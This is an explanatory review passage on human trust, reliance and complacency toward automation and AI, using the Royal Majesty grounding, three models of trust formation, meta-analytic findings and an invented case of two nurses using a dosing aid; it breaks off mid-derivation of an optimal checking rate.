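# Trust and complacency in the use of automation and AI: how person, system and context shape reliance

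## What trust, reliance and complacency mean

Human factors research, a field of psychology and engineering, studies how people work with machines, including how they trust automation. Automation means any technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process for someone, from a ship's autopilot to a program that suggests a diagnosis. Most such systems still need a person to oversee them. An officer watches the autopilot, and a doctor accepts or rejects the diagnosis. Sometimes these people stop checking and miss errors they could have caught. Psychologists call this complacency, and many have attributed it to too much trust.

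### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. The following night it ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, ten nautical miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard were killed or injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

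The autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes out of port, the receiver's antenna cable came apart at its connector and the receiver lost the satellite signal. It then switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do, estimating each new position from the last one using the ship's heading and speed. Those estimates did not account for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind slowly pushed the ship westward. The receiver chirped for one second and showed SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the change, so the map on the main console kept showing the ship on its track.

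Several checks could have exposed the error. One alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. But both positions came from dead reckoning with the same compass and speed inputs, so they agreed almost exactly while both were wrong. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres, as it would be in harbour, instead of the 3 metres usual at sea. The officers marked the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the chart could not reveal the error. A separate Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

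On the last evening the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from seeing the buoy itself, but he accepted the target as the right one because the display showed the ship on course. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer, who took over at eight, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead, and he acknowledged each report but did nothing. By then the ship had been on the wrong course for about 34 hours.

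### Predisposition, trust, reliance and outcome

Saying that the officers trusted the GPS too much conflates four things that most of the research on complacency depends on distinguishing.

A predisposition is what a person brings to a system, such as a general readiness to trust machines. Someone who buys every new gadget the day it comes out probably has that readiness. The investigators did not measure it in the officers, and their backgrounds are a poor guide to it. All four officers, including the master, had come from ships without an integrated bridge, which combines navigation and steering at one console.

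Trust concerns a particular system. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research up to the early 2000s, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A driver who expects her satnav to get her to a wedding on time trusts it in this sense, because she doesn't know the way and would mind being late. The officers seemed to trust the GPS in this way, as they testified that they considered it superior to the other position instruments on board.

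Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to a system or acting on its output. The driver relies on the satnav when she takes the turn. Some authors call this "dependence". *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) explains that others use "reliance" only for treating the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well, and "compliance" for acting on an alarm when it comes. The definition above covers both. The outcome is what follows, such as whether the driver reaches the church or the ship reaches Boston.

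Each of these can occur without the next. A gadget enthusiast may distrust a particular satnav because it has twice misdirected him. The officers of the Royal Majesty regularly trusted their GPS without relying on it. When interference with the satellite signal made the map jump about, they switched the autopilot from following the programmed track to holding a set course, and they could switch back when the signal recovered a few minutes later. During those minutes they didn't rely on the GPS positions, but they still considered the GPS their best instrument. Lee and See point out that an operator may also trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

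Relying on automation usually has no bad outcome. The ship had sailed for three years, with the autopilot normally taking its positions from the GPS, and an officer who neglected the Loran-C on any of those days would have done so without consequence. The neglect led to a grounding because a cable came loose, which the officers' attitudes did not affect.

Reliance does not always match reported trust. Drnec and colleagues cite studies in which people reported low trust in a system but relied on it anyway, particularly when they had a lot to do, and others in which people reported high trust but chose manual control.

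### The remaining terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The share of cases in which a system performs correctly | A spam filter sorts 98 messages in 100 correctly |
| Calibration | The match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do | A cook trusts the oven's timer but not its thermostat, and is right about both |
| Over-trust | Trust that exceeds what the system can do | A driver expects a lane-keeping aid to cope with roadworks, and it can't |
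| Misuse | Relying on a system where reliance is inappropriate | The same driver looks at his phone in the roadworks |
| Disuse | Rejecting a system that could have helped | A tenant disconnects a working smoke alarm because it once went off over toast |
| Monitoring | Checking a system's state or output against independent information | A passenger compares the satnav's route with the road signs |
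| Complacency potential | A tendency to monitor automation too little; authors differ on whether it is general or tied to one system | A shopper never reads the receipt from a self-service till |
| Complacent behaviour | Monitoring a system less than a stated standard requires, whether or not an error follows | A pharmacy's rule is to count every tenth machine-filled box, and an assistant counts every fiftieth |
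| Omission error | Failing to act because the system gave no alert | A driver reverses into a post because the parking sensor did not beep |
| Commission error | Following a system's wrong recommendation | A driver enters a one-way street from the wrong end on the satnav's instruction |
| Automation bias | Using a system's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself | A student accepts every change from a grammar checker without rereading the sentence |
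| Transparency | The degree to which a system shows the reasons or processes behind its output | A bank's website lists the reasons for refusing a loan |
| Performance expectancy | A user's belief that a system will be useful for the task | A tourist expects a translation app to help with the menu |

Misuse and disuse describe behaviour, while over-trust and its opposite, distrust, describe attitudes. Over-trust can lead to misuse, but a tired person who knows a system's limits can also misuse it.

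Calibration depends on both the person and the machine, so it can change when only the machine does. At noon on 9 June the officers' confidence in the GPS was roughly right, because the receiver was accurate to within 100 metres when fully working. By a quarter past one the receiver had lost the satellites for the rest of the voyage and the same confidence was over-trust, although a questionnaire would have produced the same answers at both times.

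The terms for errors also distinguish between failures that "over-trust" groups together. When the officers took no action because no alarm had sounded, they made an omission error. The chief officer's identification of the buoy is better described as automation bias, because he relied on the display to settle a question he should have settled by looking.

### How "complacency" acquired its meaning

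People in aviation safety used the term "complacency" before anyone applied it to automation. *Complacency* (1971), an article in the US Navy safety magazine *Approach*, described it as unwarranted satisfaction with one's own level of proficiency, which then deteriorates unnoticed.

In April 1976 NASA, under an agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration, opened a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and others could report hazards. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, about 62 per cent of them from pilots and other aircrew. They warned that increasing automation had brought human factors problems whose potential for serious trouble "may not be fully understood". In one of their examples, which resembles the later Royal Majesty case, radar processing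 at the Miami control centre failed for five minutes. The indicator that should have shown controllers that their display had frozen also failed, and their screens looked normal.

Another early report shows how disuse can begin. An airline pilot said that a warning system sounded the same command to pull up for several different reasons, and that a few malfunctions were enough to create real doubt about it.

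The definition that later researchers quote also dates from the reporting system's work in 1976. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the field in 2010, credit it to Billings and his co-workers, who defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. The mistaken belief is now about the machine, but the definition still centers on a feeling, which makes it awkward for investigators, who usually arrive after the event. They find that a pilot failed to look at an instrument, infer that the pilot was complacent, and then give complacency as the reason for the failure to look. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, reports critics' complaint that the term creates an illusion of understanding because it replaces one broad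 term with another without breaking it into parts.

Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, questioned whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety in the title of a 1981 paper for a Flight Safety Foundation seminar. *Complacency*, a page by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, attributes to that paper a passage saying that complacency comes from experience, training and knowledge, and causes everything from hurried checklists to poor judgement. A cause that broad is hard to test in the experiments Wiener called for, because experimenters need something they can count.

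Wiener and Renwick Curry warned in 1980 that people may come to treat a backup warning as their main source of information. The NTSB found this pattern aboard the Royal Majesty, where the officers waited for the position alarm when they should have been reading the letters on the receiver. To explain the lapse, the board could also cite a 1993 experiment on "automation-induced complacency" by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh.

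In the working definition that Parasuraman and Manzey drew from such experiments, complacency occurs when a person who has the task of monitoring an automated system monitors it less than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. This definition no longer includes self-satisfaction. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a newer questionnaire, shortens the idea to "sub-optimal monitoring", although researchers still dispute whether excess trust belongs in the definition.

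All three parts fit the Royal Majesty, but whether the officers monitored "too little", the second part, depends on the standard. The cruise line's written rule was to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, and it did not specify how. An officer who glanced at the GPS twice an hour would have satisfied it. The NTSB judged the officers by a stricter standard, the old rule of seamanship that a navigator should never depend on a single source of position. A researcher therefore has to state the standard beforehand, or the definition becomes circular, as the older one was.

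The third part also has a drawback, because it makes the label depend on luck. Two officers may neglect the Loran-C equally, but only one may have a cable come loose. The narrower term, complacent behaviour, therefore covers only the first two parts.

### Person, system and context

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' "overreliance" on the automation, the company's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the bridge system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to correct course after several cues that the ship was off its track. Researchers sort such influences into three groups. Person factors include predisposition, experience and confidence in one's own skill. System factors include reliability and the way the system displays its state. On the Royal Majesty, both made the fault easy to miss, because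 the system had a long record of good service, showed a vivid map and gave almost no warning when it failed. Context factors include workload, training, procedures and the physical and social setting of the work.

The more reliable a system is, the harder it is for a person to keep monitoring it closely. The autopilot's manufacturer wrote in the manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that performed faultlessly, and proposed automating the oversight as well.

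Of the two officers who stood the last watches, the chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship's bridge, and the second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks before. Their trust in the equipment probably differed, yet both let the map overrule, or stand in for, the view from the window. Drnec and colleagues concluded from the studies they reviewed that a given level of trust does not correspond to any one pattern of use. The officers' case can only illustrate this, because nobody measured their trust.

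People who differ in trust often behave alike, so an employer could not identify attentive supervisors from a trust questionnaire alone. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without determining it, because workload, self-confidence and immediate constraints also affect what people do. Drnec and colleagues are less satisfied with the concept of trust and want researchers to study the decision that immediately precedes the behaviour, which may or may not involve a change in trust.

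## Three models of how trust forms

Predisposition affects what a person does through trust, so how much it matters depends on how trust forms. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) explains trust between people at work, and researchers have since applied its model to machines. Lee and See (2004) based their model of trust in automation partly on the same ideas. *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) presents a third model, derived from about a decade of experiments. All three models include predisposition, but they differ on how long its influence lasts.

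An invented case makes the three models easier to compare. Ruth and Ines are nurses on the same understaffed night shift. Their ward has just received a dosing aid, a program that recommends a drip rate based on a patient's weight and latest blood results. Either nurse can check a recommendation by working out the rate from the chart, which takes about four minutes. Ruth tends to trust new machines and Ines doesn't.

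### Trust weighed against risk

Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They had in mind cases such as a supervisor deciding whether to let an employee handle an important account.

This willingness depends partly on how the truster perceives the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with figures but not with customers. Benevolence means wanting to do the truster good for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Someone can have one of these qualities and lack another. If an employee admits a mistake to a mentor who is able and honest but has no attachment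 to her, the mentor might use the admission to help the company in a way that harms her. A kind but inept mentor might damage her career by telling the wrong person. Early on, the truster can learn about integrity from third parties, but evidence of benevolence takes longer to gather.

In the model, the truster's propensity to trust is a predisposition that sets the level of trust before the truster has any information about the other party. Once information arrives, propensity still contributes to trust alongside the three perceptions, and it can also change how much those perceptions count. For example, if a manager is able and generous to one employee but dishonest with everyone else, whether that employee trusts the manager depends partly on her propensity to trust.

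Trusting somebody is not in itself risky. The risk comes with acting on the trust, which Mayer and colleagues call "risk taking in relationship". They propose that people compare their trust, *T*, with the risk they perceive in the situation, *R*, and act when

*T* > *R*.

Perceived risk here covers the possible gains and losses, leaving aside the truster's opinion of the other party. The outcome then changes how the truster sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and so changes trust at the next encounter.

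Suppose the day staff tell both nurses, Ruth and Ines, that the aid has been right about insulin. Both then rate its ability with insulin more highly, but not necessarily its ability with heparin, a drug that prevents clots and can cause bleeding. Ruth is more predisposed to trust, so she ends up trusting the aid more than Ines does on the same evidence. Suppose Ruth's trust is 6 and Ines's is 4, on the same scale as a drug's perceived risk. If the risk is 2, both nurses accept the recommendation, and if it is 8, both check it. They behave differently only when the risk is between 4 and 6. An experimenter who tested them only with very safe or very dangerous drugs would find no relation between predisposition and behaviour, even though Ruth trusted the aid more throughout.

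Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as an example of not taking the risk, and would give people who monitor more a lower score for trusting behaviour. A nurse who checks every dose has not acted on trust, however highly she rates the aid. But skipping the checks doesn't necessarily mean she trusts it. People may cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, and Ines may have none on a night when she can't spare four minutes.

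The threshold is hard to test because the model has no common unit for trust and perceived risk. The paper also states the threshold inconsistently, sometimes as a strict rule that people act whenever trust exceeds risk, and sometimes as the looser claim that trust makes action more likely. The paper is theoretical and cites earlier studies to support the view that propensity matters to behaviour. In one of them, a simulation by Conlon and Mayer, people's general willingness to trust was related to how they behaved and performed.

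The model may not apply to a dosing aid, because Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to trust in an identifiable party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. They point out that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the weather. By that test, a dosing aid is more like the weather than a colleague. Researchers have applied the model to machines anyway, with some success. Yu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, cites work by Lalot and Bertram in which the model's three perceptions predicted both trust in AI and intentions to use it.

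### Trust as part of a loop

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude rather than a willingness. They borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Ruth skipped a check because another patient's alarm was ringing, and a researcher who defined trust as behaviour would count that as trust in the aid.

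The beliefs behind trust concern three kinds of information:

- Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has done it so far.
- Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended.

These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence. Purpose fits least well, because a machine has no intentions towards its user. Lee and See refer instead to the designers' intentions, which the machine embodies. If the dosing aid's makers designed it for adults, a nurse has less reason to trust it with a child, even if it has never been wrong.

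People don't always rely on these kinds of information in the same order. Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines, had argued that it would grow as trust between people does, beginning with predictable behaviour and ending in faith. In Muir and Moray's 1996 experiment, it developed in the reverse order. Operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with faith, and judged its dependability and predictability later. Lee and See conclude that people use whatever information they have. On the first night, Ruth and Ines have a leaflet about the aid's purpose but almost no record of its performance. Trust based on only one kind of information is also more fragile. A nurse who understands why the aid lowers doses for patients with weak kidneys should lose less trust over one surprising number than a nurse who only knows that it has been right so far.

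People can process this information in three ways. The analytic route is to work out from evidence how likely the system is to help. Ines might calculate five doses by hand and compare them with the aid's. The analogical route relies on categories, rules and reputation, as when Ruth reasons that the same company made the ward's pumps, which have been fine. Rumour can also affect how people respond to a system. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this.

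The affective route works through feeling, such as unease at a rate that looks too high. Lee and See think it influences analysis more than analysis influences it. They base this partly on a gambling task in which healthy participants began to avoid risky choices, and to sweat slightly when considering them, before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, who lacked normal emotional responses, made worse choices even though their reasoning was intact. Applying these gambling results to automation is an inference, but a plausible one for a busy ward, where careful analysis takes attention that the nurses need for their patients.

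Trust then combines with other influences to form an intention to rely on the system, and using the system provides new information about it, which in turn affects trust. A person who doesn't use a system learns little about it, so trust has no chance to grow. The effect is strongest for automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because an operator can see how well it works only while it is running. A dosing aid is easier to observe because Ines could read its advice and still do her own calculation, although on a night like this she may not bother to open it.

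Ruth, by contrast, risks trusting the aid too much. She accepts a few recommendations, sees nothing go wrong and checks less. Lee and See note that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust continues to grow despite occasional faults. This can happen even if the aid stays the same, because once Ruth stops checking, she misses most of its errors.

The loop also has a time course. Lee and Moray studied operators of a simulated process plant and found that a first-order differential equation described how their trust changed. In its simplest form, the drop in trust that remains at time *t* after a passing fault is

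*D*(*t*) = *D*(0)·e^(−*t*/*τ*),

where *D*(0) is the initial drop and *τ*, the time constant, measures how slowly trust adjusts. If *τ* were 20 minutes, about 37 per cent of the drop would remain after 20 minutes and 14 per cent after 40. Their time-series model accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in the operators' overall patterns of reliance. That is a high figure, but it comes from following people through changes in a system. It doesn't imply that a single questionnaire, completed beforehand, would do as well.

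Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its resolution and specificity as well as its calibration, the match between trust and what a system can do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a software update raised the aid's accuracy from 70 to 99 per cent and Ruth's trust hardly changed, her trust would have poor resolution. Specificity can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a nurse trusts the aid's insulin function but not its heparin function. With high temporal specificity, she trusts the aid less for the hour in which the laboratory's results are late, and then trusts it again. Experiments suggest that people can achieve functional specificity. Operators who saw one automatic controller fail lost trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently.

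Lee and See write that predisposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as the relationship progresses. But they also argue that a small difference in predisposition can have a large effect if it tips the first decision about whether to use the system. Ruth switches the aid on and Ines calculates by hand, and from then on their trust diverges. Both claims can hold, depending on whether the nurses have to use the aid. If they do, they see the same results and their initial difference should fade. If use is voluntary, the initial difference determines which of them sees any results, so it can grow.

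### Layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir based their model on a review of 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013, which contained 127 studies. In each study, people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and the researchers related trust to some other variable. The model groups the reasons why trust varies into three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation, independent of the context or the particular system. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a later account of the model, lists age, gender, culture and personality among the sources of this tendency. Situational trust depends on the setting and on personal states that change with it, such as self-confidence. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* adds mood, engagement and fatigue. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes its two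 parts: initial learned trust, which exists before a person uses the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use.

The nurses differ in dispositional trust, which is their general attitude to machines. Their tiredness, the missing colleague and their confidence in their own arithmetic affect their situational trust. Their initial learned trust comes from what the day staff said about insulin. If the aid recommends a rate at two in the morning that Ruth recognises as wrong, her dynamic learned trust falls. Because of situational trust, Ruth might trust the same aid more on a chaotic Saturday than on a quiet Sunday, even if her disposition and her knowledge of the aid have not changed.

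The layers help sort influences on trust, but they are harder to separate in a particular person. A rating that Ruth gives at three in the morning would reflect all of them at once. Researchers also use the terms differently. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* describes situational trust as "trusting behavior", which brings back the confusion between attitude and action that Lee and See tried to remove. Hoff and Bashir's review has a similar problem because it included studies that measured a trust-related behaviour instead of trust. Its 127 studies support the claim that many things influence trust or use, but not every study is evidence about trust as an attitude.

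### Where the models disagree

| | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Hoff and Bashir |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the nurse judges about the aid | Ability, benevolence, integrity | Performance, process, purpose | Whatever she has learned before and during use |
| What the busy night changes | Mainly the perceived risk and the alternatives | Mainly the step from trust to intention and use | Trust itself |
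| When predisposition acts | Before any information and afterwards | Mostly early, though use can amplify it | As a standing layer beneath the others |

A researcher could test the disagreement over the busy night by asking the nurses to rate the aid on a quiet shift and on a hectic one. If only their behaviour changed, that would favour a model in which the situation acts mainly after trust has formed. If their ratings changed too, that would favour a model with a situational layer of trust. The two models overlap somewhat, since Mayer and colleagues allow that context can alter how able or honest another party seems.

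The models differ more sharply on predisposition. Suppose Ruth is more inclined to trust than Ines, and both read a hundred of the aid's recommendations and learn which were right. On Mayer and colleagues' model, Ruth should still trust the aid somewhat more at the end, because propensity keeps contributing to trust, while on Lee and See's model the gap should have narrowed. Hoff and Bashir's layered model is compatible with either result, because a layer can remain in place while its share of total trust shrinks.

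Later researchers have often arranged the layers in a sequence. In *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, a paper on fully automated driving, initial trust develops from dispositional trust and second-hand information, and trust during use develops from initial trust and what the driver observes. In *More Than a Feeling*, Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that predisposition affects later trust only through initial trust. If so, Ruth's readiness to trust machines would raise her initial trust but have no separate effect on her later trust.

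They tested their ideas by having a humanoid household robot approach participants twice, and asking each time how much they trusted it and how close they would let it come. The results supported treating predisposition, initial trust and later trust as distinct but connected. People's general propensity to trust automation affected their initial trust partly through how anxious they felt in the moment. Two approaches in a laboratory are enough to study first impressions, but not to show how much predisposition still affects trust after a month of working with a system.

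Experiments on trust between people give mixed results on whether disposition shapes initial trust. Robert, Dennis and Hung varied the characteristics and behaviour of team members, and found that a person's own disposition and the category the other person seemed to belong to dominated the initial formation of trust. Jeffries (2002), in *Subjective Norms, Dispositional Trust, and Initial Trust Development*, found that disposition did not influence initial trust, but that other people's expectations of the participants did, until they could see how the other party behaved. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) review this research and the work on machines in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, and side with the view that propensity matters early and that judgements of trustworthiness may decide the level of trust in the end. The studies agree most that observed behaviour comes to outweigh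 the initial influences on trust.

Predisposition may also affect how people learn. In several studies that Lee and See review, some people's trust changed a lot as an automated system became more or less capable, while other people's hardly changed. They suggest that people who are generally more trusting may be better at adjusting their trust, based partly on an experiment in Japan in which such people were better at predicting others' trustworthiness. If that holds for machines, Ruth could begin the night with more trust than Ines and, after a few bad recommendations, end it with less. A researcher who correlated predisposition with trust across the whole night might then find nothing, even though predisposition had affected trust throughout.

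Predisposition is also not quite as fixed as the models imply. Scores on Julian Rotter's questionnaire, the best-known measure of general trust in people, correlated at 0.56 when taken seven months apart, so many respondents changed rank relative to one another. *Remotely seeing is believing*, a recent paper that still uses the dispositional and situational layers, acknowledges that long experience can shift dispositional trust.

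### How much person, system and context matter

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate the size of an effect. An early one on robots, by Peter Hancock and colleagues, found that trust was most closely associated with the robot's characteristics, especially its performance. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016), by several of the same researchers, widened the question to automation in general. It pooled 164 comparisons between groups or conditions from 30 studies, and 63 correlations (*r*) from 16 studies. The comparisons are expressed as *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

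Person and system factors looked about equally important in the group comparisons, with *g* at 0.49 for the person and 0.53 for the automation. But the correlation with trust was much weaker for person factors (*r* = 0.16) than for automation factors (*r* = 0.41). Squaring these correlations shows that person factors share under 3 per cent of their variance with trust, and automation factors about 17 per cent. One possible reason the two methods differ is that experimenters often compare very different groups, such as experts and novices, while a correlation also includes the people in between. The correlation is more relevant for predicting one person's trust from a questionnaire. But person factors include much more than predisposition, so neither figure measures the effect of predisposition alone. Schaefer and colleagues could not calculate the effect of the environment because too few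 studies had examined it.

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise for AI with data from 65 articles. Person, system and context were all statistically significant predictors of trust, as were many individual factors, including the AI's reliability and its resemblance to a human. Significance doesn't rank them by importance, since a weak effect can be significant if enough people take part. Some of the influences had no bearing on how well the AI performed. Hancock, a co-author, concluded in a 2021 talk, *Trust in AI*, that designers could use the model to increase trust even in malevolent systems. He also called the body of rigorous research "threadbare", and context was among its least studied parts.

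Yu's thesis contains a larger meta-analysis, covering 592 effects from 120 studies found in a search up to April 2023. It does not include generative AI such as ChatGPT. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error.

| Group | Factor | Correlation with trust in AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Attitude to technology | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Person | Propensity to trust | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
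| Person | Experience with AI | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| System | Quality of its information | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| System | Transparency | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| System | Performance | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Task | Risk | 0.03 | Not significant |
| Context | Social influence | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | Ability | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | Benevolence | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 |
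| Perceived trustworthiness | Integrity | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 |

Here the person no longer looks like the weakest influence, but that depends on what counts as predisposition. Propensity to trust shares only about 6 per cent of its variance with trust in AI, while attitude to technology shares about 42 per cent, though the latter estimate is very imprecise. If both count, predisposition seems to matter a great deal. Age, gender and most personality traits had correlations with trust close to zero.

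The correlation for propensity varies widely, and Yu calculated that in most settings its true value would lie between −0.09 and 0.58. Lee and See's model could explain this spread if some studies tested people at first contact and others tested them after long use. Yu did not test whether stage of use explains the variation, so this remains a guess.

Of Mayer and colleagues' three perceptions, ability matters far more than benevolence or integrity when the other party is an AI. This may be partly because people who have just rated a system as capable are likely to rate it as trustworthy on the next line of the questionnaire. The near-zero result for task risk fits Mayer and colleagues' view that people weigh risk against trust when they act, and fits poorly with the idea that a risky situation changes trust itself. The strong result for social influence, a person's belief that people important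 to them want them to use the AI, suggests that what the day staff say about the dosing aid could matter more than its leaflet.

Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, expects such differences between people to grow. He argues that as machines become more intelligent, trusting them will become more like trusting a person, and users will disagree more about what makes a machine trustworthy. He offers this as a hypothesis, without data. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, have since proposed a separate model of how people assess trustworthiness, arguing that trust can match a system's trustworthiness only if people assess it accurately.

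These meta-analyses estimate which factors correlate with trust, not how well trust predicts reliance. Yu's comes closest to measuring reliance because it includes studies that measured trust by what people did, such as following an AI's advice. In those studies, the AI's performance correlated with trust at 0.14, compared with 0.28 in studies that measured trust as an attitude. Older people reported slightly less trust in AI (−0.06) but showed slightly more in their behaviour (0.13). A formal test found no significant difference between the types of measure, so these contrasts are tentative. They suggest that if a designer raises users' trust ratings, reliance may not rise by the same amount or among the same users.

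## Whether complacency is excess trust or insufficient checking

If trust ratings and reliance can change separately, it matters which of them "complacency" refers to. Researchers and accident investigators have used the word in three ways. Some mean over-trust, or treat over-trust as the cause of complacency. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, described over-trust as the basis of both complacency and automation bias, and reasoned that both should decrease once people had seen the automation fail. Others mean behaviour, specifically monitoring that falls below some standard. In accident reports, investigators often use the word as a judgement, made because something went wrong and somebody could have noticed.

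The nurses Ruth and Ines, who use a dosing aid, can serve as test cases. Suppose Ruth has learned that the aid is wrong about once in 500 recommendations, and trusts it exactly that much. She works out every tenth rate by hand, but the wrong recommendation is one she doesn't check. Ines still distrusts the aid, but three of her patients are getting worse at once and she can't spare four minutes for the calculation. She enters the recommended rate, which is also wrong.

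| Meaning of "complacent" | Ruth, well calibrated | Ines, distrustful and busy |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the system too much | No | No |
| Monitors below a standard | Yes if the standard is every dose, no if it is every tenth | Yes, unless the standard allows for workload |
| Earns the label after an accident | Yes if the patient comes to harm | Yes if the patient comes to harm |

Neither nurse trusts the aid too much, so over-trust does not explain either error. Judging complacency by whether harm results makes the judgement depend on luck. Judging it against a standard for checking is more promising, but someone has to decide how much checking is enough.

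### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued for such a standard in *Attention and complacency* (2000), and Moray did so again in 2003. A person who supervises several things can look at only one at a time, so while checking the autopilot they can't watch the engine or the radar. A sensible supervisor checks each system according to how often it is likely to need action, and so rarely checks a reliable one. The supervisor will therefore sometimes be looking elsewhere when the reliable system fails, and will notice the failure late or, if it is brief, not at all. Even someone who monitors as well as possible will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove that the person monitored badly.

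Moray and Inagaki criticised experiments that inferred complacency from missed failures, including the 1993 monitoring experiment that the NTSB cited in the Royal Majesty case. They argued that researchers must record how often people look at a system and compare that with how often they ought to look. They called monitoring at the best rate "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered. Only a person who looks less often than that is complacent. A person who looks more often is "sceptical", which is also a fault because a supervisor who catches every lapse of the autopilot may do so by neglecting the engine. They also objected to the word "complacent" on moral grounds. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they write that to describe behaviour as complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system.

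They used the sampling theorem from communications engineering to find the best rate. If a signal has no component faster than *W* cycles an hour, readings taken slightly more often than 2*W* times an hour are enough to reconstruct it completely. A tank whose level rises and falls at most three times an hour therefore needs a little over six readings an hour, and further readings add nothing. Taking too few can be misleading. For example, someone who read the tank exactly once per cycle would see the same level every time and think it was steady.

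The theorem is a poor guide to supervising automation, though, because it concerns how fast a signal changes, not how often a machine breaks down. When the Royal Majesty's antenna cable came loose, the receiver stopped working instantly. An instantaneous change has components of every frequency, so strictly no rate of checking would satisfy the theorem. A supervisor also only needs to notice when a gauge goes wrong in a way that matters, not reconstruct everything it has done.

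Most importantly, the theorem doesn't account for the time and effort a check takes or how much the check is worth. A goldfish bowl and a reactor's cooling tank would need checking equally often if their levels fluctuated equally fast, and a one-second glance would count the same as a four-minute calculation. These objections are reasons not to use the theorem to set the standard for checking, but they don't justify inferring that an operator who missed a failure was complacent.

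### How many checks a system deserves

A simple calculation, an illustration and not Moray's own, can include the losses from both failures and checks. Suppose failures happen at random, *r* times an hour on average, and each continues until a check reveals it. A failure causes a loss of *L* for each hour it goes undetected. Each check causes a loss of *c*, in the same units, which might represent the other work the supervisor leaves undone.

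With *n* evenly spaced checks an hour, a failure lasts on average for half the interval between checks, or 1/(2*n*) hours. If failures are rare, the expected cost per hour is

*C*(*n*) = *cn* + *rL*/(2*n*).

More checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, *c* − *rL*/(2*n*²), equals zero, which gives

*n* = √(*rL*/(2*c*)).

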